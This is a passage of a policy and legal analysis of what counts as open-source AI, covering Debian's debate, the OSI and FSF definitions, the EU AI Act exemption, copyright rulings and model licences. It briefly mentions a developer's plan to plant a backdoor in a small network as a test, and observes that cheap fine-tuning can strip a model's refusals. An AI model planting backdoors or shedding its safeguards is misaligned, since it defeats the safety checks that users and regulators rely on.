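Zhou's last reason was security. He thought most people in the discussion assumed trained models were trustworthy. He planned to plant a backdoor in a small network using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, and only software and data already in main. Then he would ask those who call weights the preferred form to repair the network by modifying its numbers. This would be a fair challenge to anyone who thinks weights are enough for every change, though Hartman could answer that he would try further training instead of editing the numbers by hand.

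Allbery supported the withdrawal and said that he and many other developers had found they had not thought the matter through as well as they had believed.

### What Debian has decided since

Pappacoda had supported Zhou's proposal, but in his November 2025 talk he still treated the question as open. He said that language models were too large for Debian to retrain, but suggested this might change. One project had trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in 20 minutes. The original dataset for GPT-2 was 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package was about one gigabyte. But TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training very small models, takes up about two gigabytes.

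Glaser resubmitted his proposal in February 2026, during a discussion about whether contributors should use AI tools. Under one clause, anything people make with a generative model can be no freer than the model. Ansgar, another developer, replied that this would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and everything that depends on them, and asked what the plan was. Glaser had already said that he had little time to spend on the matter.

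In August 2026, Debian voted on AI-assisted contributions, such as packaging scripts or translations that a volunteer writes with a chatbot. Debian (2026) counted 425 votes on eight proposals. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits these tools and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. It beat the option of rejecting all the proposals by 281 votes to 126. A failed proposal to ban such contributions explicitly left AI-related software out of its scope.

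A volunteer may therefore use a chatbot to help prepare a package, but the vote did not settle whether the chatbot's weights could go into main. The winning text leaves Debian's existing rules on software freedom in force, and Debian's list of votes still shows the 2025 resolution as withdrawn. To reject a model because its training data is missing, a reviewer would have to cite the second guideline, which requires source code but does not define it.

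## How standards bodies and the EU define an open model

Debian still has no rule for models, but the Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. The Initiative's older Open Source Definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear idea what that form was for an AI system, so it consulted developers, researchers and other volunteers. Version 1.0 was still on its website in July 2026.

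The European Union's AI Act puts duties on anyone who releases a general-purpose model but exempts open-source models from some of them, so officials need a definition to decide which models qualify.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative applies the free-software movement's four freedoms to AI systems. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, this form consists of data information, code and parameters, all of which developers have to supply.

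Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must cover all the data, including any that the developers can't share. They must explain where the data came from, what it contains, how they obtained and selected it, and how they labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list the data that is public or available from a third party, even for a fee, and say where to get it. SmolLM2's developers could do most of this by pointing to their datasets and documenting their filters. If they had also trained the model on a hospital's private letters, they could have withheld the letters but would have had to describe them just as thoroughly.

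The definition doesn't specify what makes two systems substantially equivalent. The term could mean similar test scores or similar answers to most questions, but it can hardly mean identical weights, since even the original developers may get different weights from a second training run. A description might be good enough to achieve one kind of similarity but not another. The only sure way to check a description is to build the system from it, which few people can afford.

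It is also unclear whether developers must publish data they are free to share. The definition requires only a list of public data and its location, but the Initiative says in its FAQ that data anyone may copy and pass on "must be shared". A developer who only links to someone else's collection seems to satisfy the definition but perhaps not the FAQ. The difference would matter if the collection disappeared from the web.

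The Open Source Initiative's code requirement covers the complete source code for training and running the system, under a licence the Initiative has approved. The code must show exactly how the developers processed the data and trained the model, and it includes their settings, tests and tokeniser. The Initiative's older definition, for software, doesn't require anyone to publish a compiler, and programmers can use a proprietary one to build open-source software. The Initiative explains that compilers follow standards, so one can replace another, but training code isn't standardised in this way.

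The Open Source Initiative defines parameters as the weights and any other configuration settings. Developers must release them on terms that the Initiative has approved. It chose the word "terms" over "licences" because it isn't clear that anyone can own weights under copyright. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints and the final state of the optimiser (the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight) only as examples of what a developer might include. Both would help someone continue the original training smoothly.

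The Open Source Initiative applies the same requirements to developers who release only the weights, or the weights with the network's design and inference code, rather than a whole system. They can call the release "open source weights" or an "open source model" only if they also publish the data information and the code that produced the weights. The Initiative therefore rejects the argument that weights are their own source, although it agrees that they are part of the source.

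### Why the Initiative doesn't require all the data

The FAQ sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows people to do with it.

| Class | Example | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and pass it on | A freely licensed encyclopedia | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Articles on a news site | Say exactly where to get it |
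| Obtainable: others can acquire it, perhaps for a fee | A commercial photo archive | Say exactly where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patients' records | Describe it in detail |

The Initiative's strongest reasons for allowing all four are legal. A hospital, for example, can train a model on patients' records but not publish them. Communities may protect Indigenous knowledge under rules that don't fit open licensing. A developer who is confident that it can lawfully use a text at home can't promise that recipients abroad can too, because countries differ on fair use and on when a work enters the public domain. All Things Open adds that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. The Initiative argues that a definition requiring all the data would confine open-source developers to openly licensed material, while their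 proprietary competitors could train on far more.

These reasons show that requiring the data would have drawbacks, but not that the data isn't source. The Initiative makes two other arguments for that claim. The first is that data does not program a model the way source code programs the Linux kernel. People write the kernel, can read it and can rebuild it reliably, whereas a model gains abilities during training that its developers may be unable to predict or reproduce. This is true, but nobody writes the weights or can read them either, and the Initiative counts the weights as part of the preferred form.

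The other argument is based on practice, as volunteers who analysed existing systems concluded that the training and data-processing code mattered more than the data when people modify a system. A January 2025 presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source within organisations, includes the objection that the original code evidently isn't needed either, since people have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities without it. This objection is difficult for the Initiative to answer. If common practice decides the matter, the weights and some ordinary fine-tuning software are enough. If rarer and deeper changes count as well, it is hard to see why the list should include the code but not the data.

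The Initiative's best reply is that people can fork a system without its private data. Someone could take the published code and train a new system on the public data alone. Or a second hospital could follow the description to assemble its own patients' records in the same structure and train its own version. Both need the code and a good description, but not the first hospital's records. The definition is therefore a reasonable standard for people who want to build their own similar system.

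But it doesn't fulfil the FAQ's promise to put everyone on the same footing as the original developers. Only the first hospital can delete one patient's faulty record and retrain the model. If that hospital would rather work from its records than from the weights, its model fails Hartman's parity condition but can still meet the Initiative's definition.

### Which models pass

The Initiative's volunteers tested the definition on several models while drafting it. The models that passed were EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo (an ancestor of Olmo 3), Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder. The Initiative thought BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different licences or legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable terms, or both.

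These models are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. None of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman checked gave access to the training code, so all of them would fail on that point alone, whatever their licences. The OSPO Alliance's presentation lists, among the criticisms of the definition, that none of the leading commercial releases meet it.

The Initiative stresses that its results were not certifications. It will assess only legal documents and doesn't plan to review individual models, just as it has never reviewed individual programs. For now, developers mostly judge their own releases. Reviewing only legal documents works fairly well for ordinary software, where anyone can see whether a project with an approved licence comes with its source code. Checking whether a description of 11 trillion tokens is complete is much harder. Open Future's *The Open Source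 AI Definition is a step forward*, a mostly favourable assessment, concludes that a compliance process would have to examine the systems themselves as well as their licences.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy's objection

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects and enforces the GPL, thinks it is too early for a definition that existing products can satisfy. Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy said he did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires training only on publicly available data. According to the OSPO Alliance's presentation, he expected finding a reasonable answer to take "at least a decade".

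The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* deals only with tools that help people write programs. It is an aspiration, describing what such tools should be like whether or not anyone can build them yet. The Conservancy avoided any procedure that would automatically endorse what companies already do, because it feared they would use a more accommodating process to claim that their products were "FOSS enough" (FOSS is free and open-source software). It admits that its proposal may seem unrealistic, but says the same was true of nearly every proposal in the history of free software until somebody carried it out.

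The Conservancy has a point, since Stallman's plan to write a complete free operating system did sound unrealistic in 1983. But volunteers could write the GNU system one program at a time on ordinary computers. Training a capable language model only on freely licensed text takes a great deal of such text and a lot of money for computing, and an ambitious goal doesn't provide either. An aspiration also does little to help a developer who has to decide this year what to publish.

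### The Free Software Foundation's position

According to FOSS Force, the Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning application can be free only if all its training data respects the four freedoms. Describing the data is not enough, and neither is letting people download it without allowing them to redistribute it.

The Foundation bases this position on what users need to study and modify a machine-learning application, and so control their own computing, rather than on treating the data as source code. In slides for a February 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels, its speakers wrote that the parts of such an application that aren't software have "no equivalent of 'source code'". In their view, users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further, and they need the data to do that.

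This avoids much of the argument about whether training resembles compiling. It also sets the Foundation apart from Bruce Perens, who thinks his original Open Source Definition already covers AI. In his view, the training data is the model's source code and has to meet the same terms. FOSS Force found his answer too general to be much use, since it doesn't deal with data that nobody can legally publish.

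The Foundation separates the question of whether an application is free from whether it is wrong to use or distribute it. In an October 2024 statement, it accepted that some developers have "valid moral reasons" for withholding training data, such as personal medical records. It would still call the application as a whole nonfree, but using it could be ethically excusable. The Foundation is usually much less forgiving of nonfree programs. It would argue that the developer of a nonfree word processor could always release the source code, while a hospital would wrong its patients by publishing their records.

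The Foundation and the Initiative could agree on every fact about the hospital's model and still label it differently. The Initiative would call it open source if the hospital published everything else, because it wants open-source AI to exist in medicine. The Foundation would call it nonfree and tell doctors that they may have good reason to use it. A participant in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, preferred the Foundation's answer as more consistent. He pointed out that for many models most of the work is collecting and curating the data, and outsiders can't join in that work if they can't see the data. The disadvantage is that a hospital that publishes all it lawfully can gets the same label as a company that publishes only the weights.

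The Foundation has not turned these principles into finished criteria. At FOSDEM its speakers called them a work in progress, said they weren't machine-learning experts and asked the audience for comments, according to a transcript of the talk from the Free Software Foundation (2025). In March 2026 the Foundation urged Anthropic, which had trained models on a book whose copyright the Foundation holds, to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes much the same list from a Foundation post a month later, which criticised licences that forbid harmful uses.

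In May 2026 the Free Software Foundation's *Machine Learning Team* page still described the subject as something the Foundation was working on. The page is part of the Foundation's directory of free programs, which for now assesses only the software in a machine-learning application, not its data or model, so a program's listing there doesn't mean that its model is free. The December issue of the Foundation's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2026), lists no criteria among its contents.

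### The Model Openness Framework

The Initiative and the Foundation both give a yes-or-no verdict. In 2024, White, Haddad and colleagues proposed a graded alternative, the Model Openness Framework, with support from the Linux Foundation. It lists the components of a release, from weights to research papers, and specifies that each should have an open licence suited to its type. It sorts models into three classes, each of which includes all the requirements of the class before it.

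| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Open Model | Network design, final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents ("cards") describing the model and its data |
| Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| Open Science | Training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper |

Olmo 3 comes with its data, checkpoints and code, which are the main things the Open Science class requires. A well-documented open-weight model under a permissive licence could qualify for the Open Model class but would fail the Initiative's definition. The Open Model class may be enough for someone who only wants to fine-tune a model.

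According to Open Future, the Initiative drew on the Linux Foundation's work when it drafted its own list of components. But the Initiative requires data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Open Science, so a model could qualify as Open Tooling and still fail the Initiative's definition. The hospital's model could meet that definition but would not qualify as Open Science, because the patients' records are missing.

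A fixed order of classes also hides some useful differences. The hospital might publish its data-processing code and a detailed description of the records, while another developer publishes only a brief data card. Both models would be in the Open Tooling class. Someone choosing between them would have to look at the list of components, which is probably the most useful part of the framework.

### What the EU requires for its exemption

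The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They fall on the "provider", usually whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public repository. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 on how it would apply the rules, and said it would revise the guidelines as the technology and the market changed. A developer who relies on them should therefore check for later amendments to both the guidelines and the Act.

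The Commission's main sign that a model is general-purpose is that its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the number for a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For SmolLM2, this gives 6 × 1.7 billion × 11 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²³. A model that can run on a phone can therefore fall just within the Act's rules.

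To get the open-source exemption, a provider must meet conditions about the licence, money and publication. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission. The provider may require credit, or require people who pass on the model to keep the same terms, as copyleft does. The Commission also accepts proportionate terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the guidelines that a licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond requiring credit or the same terms.

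The provider also can't charge for the model, and the Commission reads this broadly. A provider fails the condition if people can get the model only from its own website and have to look at advertisements there. It also generally fails if users have to hand over personal data. It may still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model remains usable without them.

Finally, the provider has to publish the weights, information about the network's design and information about how to use the model. The usage information includes the model's abilities and limitations and the technical instructions people need to build it into a product. The provider doesn't have to publish the training code, the data-processing code or the data. This definition comes closest of all to treating weights as source, although the Act doesn't use the preferred-form test.

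### Which duties remain

The exemption covers only three duties. An exempt provider doesn't have to write detailed technical documentation for regulators, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that a provider who has published the weights and explained the design has already been fairly transparent.

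But the Commission observes that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. Exempt providers must therefore still publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

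Under the Commission's template for this summary, providers list their main datasets and kinds of source. For scraped web pages, large providers name the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies can list fewer. They don't have to list individual pages or books. A newspaper could find out that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but a writer who suspects that a model learned from her book might find only the name of a large collection of books, not her title.

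The training data summary that EU law requires is much less detailed than the Open Source Initiative's data information, so a skilled person couldn't build a similar model from it. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Initiative can only refuse to call a closed model open source, but the EU requirement covers closed models too, so OpenAI must publish something about its training data.

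Providers who released a model before 2 August 2025, including SmolLM2's, have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in a memo on the template. Some of them may no longer know exactly what data they used. If the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the Commission won't make them retrain a model or have it unlearn data, but they must disclose the gap and justify it. In Debian, Weyer had objected that outsiders can't tell a lost source from a secret one. The Commission is better placed to do so because it can demand information from a provider. Since 2 August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

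### Systemic risk and modified models

The exemption doesn't apply to a model that the Act classes as having "systemic risk", however open its licence. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 90 times as many as SmolLM2's, and the Commission can also designate other models as having it. The provider must then prepare all the documentation, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

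This follows from the exemption's purpose, which is to spare providers from transparency duties when they have already been transparent. Publishing the weights tells people more about a model but doesn't make it less dangerous. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so even a perfectly free licence would not have exempted that model.

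Under the Commission's guideline, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For SmolLM2, this would mean training on roughly 3.7 trillion more tokens. The firm that fine-tunes it on help-desk answers uses 7.5 million tokens, far below the threshold. Anyone who exceeds the threshold has to document and summarise only the modification and the data used for it.

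If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. The Commission set the limit relative to the original's computing because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computing. It expects few modifiers to cross the limit today but more in future.

The amount of computing used is a poor measure of some changes that matter for safety. Training on a few thousand examples may be enough to remove a model's refusals, and this takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the one-third limit. The Commission calls that limit only indicative. Its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It might therefore treat a dangerous modification that used little computing as a new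 model, but the guidelines give modifiers little reason to expect this.

### The definitions compared

This table omits the Conservancy's statement, because the statement sets a goal for programming tools rather than a test for existing releases. The Foundation's column is based on its public statements so far.

| Component | Open Source Initiative | Free Software Foundation | Lowest class in the Model Openness Framework | EU exemption |
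|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Required | Required | Open Model | Required |
| Network design | Required | Required | Open Model | Information about it |
| Code to run the model | Required | Required | Open Tooling | Instructions for use and integration |
| Training code and settings | Required | Required | Open Tooling | Not required |
| Data-processing code | Required | Required | Open Science | Not required |
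| Description of the data | Enough to build an equivalent system | Not a substitute for the data | Open Model (a data card) | A public summary, which all providers owe |
| Training data | What can lawfully be shared, according to the FAQ | All of it, under free terms | Open Science | Not required |

All of these bodies require the weights, but only the Foundation requires all the data in every case. The definitions differ largely because each body uses the label for a different purpose. The Commission uses it to decide who can skip some paperwork, which takes only the weights and basic documentation. The Initiative wants outsiders to be able to build similar systems, including in fields with private data. The Foundation wants users to be able to change everything about the system they have.

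### Llama and the open-source label

Companies have good reason to call their models open source, because many programmers prefer open-source tools and the label can now reduce a provider's legal duties in the EU. The best-known dispute over the label is about Llama, which Meta has repeatedly called open source. When Meta launched Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promoting it as open-source AI. He argued that organisations could fine-tune the model for their own needs and run it wherever they liked without depending on a single supplier.

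But Llama 3.1's licence prohibited a list of uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for permission. In January 2025 the Foundation announced that it was "not a free software license", as Slashdot reported. The Foundation objected that the licence denied users their freedom and claimed powers for Meta that only elected lawmakers should have. *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* (O'Brien, 2026), published on the Foundation's website, still called the Llama models proprietary.

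When the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, Meta told reporters that it agreed with the Initiative on many things but not on the definition. Meta said that there was no single definition of open-source AI, and that older definitions of open source did not cover the complexity of modern models. It added that Llama was free and openly available, and that the restrictions in its licence and use policy helped to keep people safe.

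Meta is right that the definitions disagree, and its argument is a fair answer to the objection that Llama comes without its training data, but it is a much weaker defence of the licence. The limit on large companies has nothing to do with the complexity of neural networks, and the same condition would have disqualified an ordinary program under the old Open Source Definition. The Foundation also rejects such limits, and the Commission gives thresholds based on the number of users as an example of what a licence can't contain. The limit also has little to do with safety, since it depends on a company's size, not on how it uses the model.

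Calling Llama "open-weight" avoids most of this dispute, but people still have to read the licence to find out what they may do with the weights.

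## What copyright and licences can require of a model

A licence can set conditions because copying a work without permission infringes copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and a condition such as "publish your source" becomes much harder to enforce.

Copyright can also restrict a model because other people own most of the text it learned from. Somebody who photocopies a novel gets no copyright in the photocopy, but the photocopy can still infringe the novelist's. Weights could likewise have no copyright of their own but contain infringing copies of other people's work.

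### Who owns the weights

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are largely not copyrightable. American copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not procedures or methods. No person wrote the weights, and they are in effect the procedure by which a model turns input into output.

A compiled program is a closer comparison for model weights than a photograph is. A photographer owns the copyright in a picture without placing every speck of colour, but does choose what the picture will show. SmolLM2's team chose its data mixtures to raise test scores and had no idea what the weights would look like. No person chooses a compiled program's machine instructions one by one either, but copyright covers them because they carry over what the programmer wrote. If weights carry over anyone's expression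 in this way, it is mostly that of the people who wrote the web pages.

Legal protection for a model's weights may differ between countries. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. The EU has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, though a file of weights would be an unusual database because a reader can learn nothing from a single weight.

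Training and inference code are ordinary programs, so copyleft applies to them as usual. But it doesn't spread from the training software to the model. Under version 3 of the GPL, a program's output falls under the licence only if the output itself contains the covered work.

### Whether a model contains its training data

In November 2025 courts in Munich and London reached opposite results on whether a model contained copies of the works it had learned from.

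In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when asked. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), this took no deceptive prompting, and the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models". OpenAI relied on the German exception for text and data mining. The court accepted this exception for copies made while preparing the training data, but not for lyrics that the model had memorised (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It held that both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers broke copyright law, even though the model stored them only as probability values spread over many parameters (CMS, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*).

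A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, said that Stability AI had trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge agreed that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that this model wasn't one, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had.

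The two cases ended differently partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show that the model output particular lyrics, while Getty's case did not depend on the weights containing its pictures. A model can also contain some works and not others. The two web collections SmolLM2 was trained on take up roughly 6,000 times as much space as its weights, so the weights can't hold more than a small part of that text word for word.

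Legal commentators still disagree about what counts as storing a work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its purpose and undermined the EU's exception for data mining. The blog TechnoLlama described parts of the reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing. The court's conclusion about the lyrics seems sensible. A person can't read the song in a compressed music file either, but the file is a copy because a player can recover the song from it. It would be much harder to argue that a model contains a copy of a text it was trained on but can't output.

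OpenAI announced it would appeal, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, and the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2025, the judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal.

American courts have mostly asked whether training is fair use, rather than whether weights are copies. The law firm Taylor Wessing found no analysis of weights as copies in Kadrey v Meta, a case about training Llama on books. The judge in Bartz v Anthropic called training on books "quintessentially transformative" and therefore lawful, Fortune (2025) reported, but did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out that the ruling did not decide whether a model's output can infringe, because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Claude reproduced their books.

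### GPL code in the training data

Many programmers would like the GPL to apply to any model trained on GPL code. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) reports that no court had yet held that it does, and that the main free-software and open-source organisations were cautious about asking a court to do so. But in the litigation over GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, the judge let some claims based on open-source licences go ahead.

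The GPL may not bind a developer who trains a model on GPL-licensed code. Version 3 defines modifying a program as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so if training is fair use, the developer needs no permission and never has to accept the licence. The EU's exception for data mining also removes the need for permission, but copyright holders can opt out of commercial mining. If they do, a commercial developer who wants to train on their code needs a licence and has to follow its conditions.

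*Share Alike and ML*, a University of Amsterdam study, examined the problem under EU law for the Creative Commons licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms. It attributed most of the difficulty to the licences themselves, whose concepts of "adapted material" and "technical modification" fit trained models badly. The journal version, *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*, also described practical obstacles, such as tracing which uses during training needed permission and finding protected material in a model's output.

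The GPL is most likely to apply to a model that has memorised GPL code. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum criticised an early draft of the Open Source AI Definition by training a model with five million weights to reproduce the GPL-licensed source code of the 1994 Linux kernel. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes how he published the whole pipeline under MIT, a licence with almost no conditions. Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who distributes this model also distributes the kernel, so the GPL still applies to the kernel despite the MIT label. The case is much weaker for an ordinary language model, which may have memorised only a few GPL functions among trillions of tokens.

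Even a developer who breaks the GPL doesn't automatically have to release a model under it. Courts usually order an infringer to stop and to pay damages. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The court did not order OpenAI to publish anything about how it built the model. According to IRIS Merlin, GEMA has said in a separate case against Suno, a music generator, that it wants licence fees for training and output.

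The same reasoning applies to output. If a chatbot repeats a GPL function word for word, the function is still under the GPL, but a new function that does the same job probably isn't, because copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. Glaser's proposal to Debian went further, treating all of a model's output as derived from its training data.

Some authors have tried to write that view into their terms. The documentation of Remind, a calendar program under the GPL, says that anyone who trains a model on its code must release everything the model produces under the GPL. Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped draft version 3 of the GPL, doubted that this works. Commenting on LWN as rfontana (2026), in *Is it free software?*, he wrote that the statement probably makes Remind's licence different from the GPL, and may make it non-free.

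Developers can also use a model to avoid copyleft. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, had an AI agent rewrite it in about five working days. He then replaced its copyleft licence, the LGPL, with MIT. Hatta cites an analysis that found less than 1.3 per cent structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer could hardly claim to have started afresh after maintaining the old code for a decade. Nobody had taken the dispute to court when Hatta wrote about it. Hatta thinks the larger threat to copyleft is economic, because following the licence used to be cheaper than rewriting a big program.

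### The Foundation's response to the Anthropic settlement

In July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v Anthropic. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

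One of the books in Anthropic's data was *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's biography of Richard Stallman. The Free Software Foundation holds a copyright in it and received a notice about the settlement, as Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports. The book is under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence for manuals and other texts, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without paying. So the Foundation asked Anthropic to share the model and everything used to make it, instead of money, in a March 2026 statement that Slashdot reproduced. It didn't announce a lawsuit, and said that a small organisation has to pick its battles. But it said that if it joined such a case and found a violation of its licence, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation".

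The Foundation would have trouble getting this from a judge. The court in Bartz ruled that the training was lawful, and the settlement compensates people for pirated copies. Because anyone may copy the Foundation's book, downloading it may not have infringed the Foundation's rights, wherever Anthropic got it. A settlement is more promising, because the two sides can agree to terms that no court would impose. But Anthropic would have little reason to give up its training data over one book that it could have got for free.

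### What licences ask of someone who changes a model

Since copyright in the data gives outsiders little control, what people must do with a published model depends mainly on the licence its developer chose. Most of these licences don't require anyone to disclose data or code.

| Licence | What someone who publishes a changed model must do | Must they disclose code or data? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices; Apache also requires them to mark changed files | No |
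| OpenMDW | Keep the licence and notices | No |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Pass on the terms, credit Llama and put its name in the new model's name | No |
| Responsible AI Licences | Pass on the list of forbidden uses | No |
| GPL, applied to weights | Use the same licence and supply the source | Yes, whatever counts as source |
| Contextual Copyleft (proposed) | Follow copyleft terms if the model learned from covered work | Yes, whatever counts as source |

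MIT and Apache are permissive software licences, which let people keep their changes secret. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models, to accompany the Model Openness Framework. Software licences barely cover weights or datasets, whereas OpenMDW covers everything in a release and deals with database rights and patents as well as copyright. It puts no conditions on a model's output. A developer can take a fully open model under OpenMDW, train it on secret data and publish only the new weights. Hatta points out that the Linux Foundation chose not to make OpenMDW copyleft, and suggests that it may need to reconsider for much more capable systems.

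Company licences often add rules about use. Meta's policy for Llama and Google's for Gemma both forbid harassment, for example, in different words.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, grew out of research projects such as BigScience, which made the language model BLOOM. They let people copy and change a model but forbid certain uses. An OpenRAIL licence also requires anyone who passes on the model, or a changed version, to impose the same limits on the next user. This resembles copyleft, except that the licence passes on limits on use instead of a duty to share source.

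McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who wrote the licences, argue in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) that developers should be able to publish their work without permitting every use of it. Their web tool puts ten standard restrictions in each licence and lets people add up to 15 more. People made over 300 licences with it in 14 months. McDuff and colleagues also found that, of the nearly 650,000 models on Hugging Face with a licence, 12.1 per cent used one that restricts use and 61.5 per cent used an ordinary open-source licence.

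McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption, and the number of models has grown. Their percentage comes to about 78,000 models, while *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* counted 41,700 in January 2024. But the earlier paper put the share at over 20 per cent, so if the counts are comparable, the licences have lost share to ordinary open-source ones.

The Free Software Foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical in April 2026. As Slashdot quotes it, the Foundation objected that the licences don't require developers to share what it had asked Anthropic for, so a developer can comply with one and still control its users. The Foundation thinks strong copyleft licences and public support for free tools would do more against injustice than limits on use.

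The complaint about missing source is correct, but the MIT licence doesn't require source either, and the Foundation accepts it as free. The real dispute is about the limits on use. Freedom 0 covers bad purposes too, and Responsible AI Licences restrict it for models their drafters consider dangerous. Choosing between these positions depends partly on whether the limits prevent any harm, and McDuff and colleagues admit that tools for finding out who breaks the terms are "severely lacking".

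*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying copyleft through the training data instead of the finished model. Programmers could put the proposed licence on their code, which would extend copyleft to any generative model trained on it. Fontana's worry about Remind doesn't apply in the same way, because this licence states the condition in its text and isn't presented as the GPL. But if fair use lets an American developer train without permission, the developer can ignore the condition. The licence may work better in the EU for programmers who opt out of commercial data mining, because developers then need a licence to train on their code.

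A second difficulty is that a model learns from the work of millions of authors. If some of them required the GPL for the model and others required a different copyleft licence, a developer might have no way to satisfy everyone. In the journal version of their paper, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) also think their licence offers a good balance of benefit and risk only alongside regulation, because people can do more harm by misusing an open model than by misusing most open software.

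### A copylefted model and a hospital's letters

Suppose a developer publishes a fully open language model under version 3 of the GPL. A hospital fine-tunes it on 5,000 private letters to draft discharge summaries, and wants to publish the fine-tuned model. Assume for now that copyright covers the weights and the licence binds the hospital.

| Item | If source means weights | If source means data |
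|---|---|---|
| The new weights | Must publish | Must publish, as the model itself |
| Code needed to run them | Must publish | Must publish |
| Fine-tuning code and settings | Probably, if others need them to make changes | Must publish |
| The 5,000 letters | May keep private | Must publish |
| The original training data | Need not supply | Must supply or link to |

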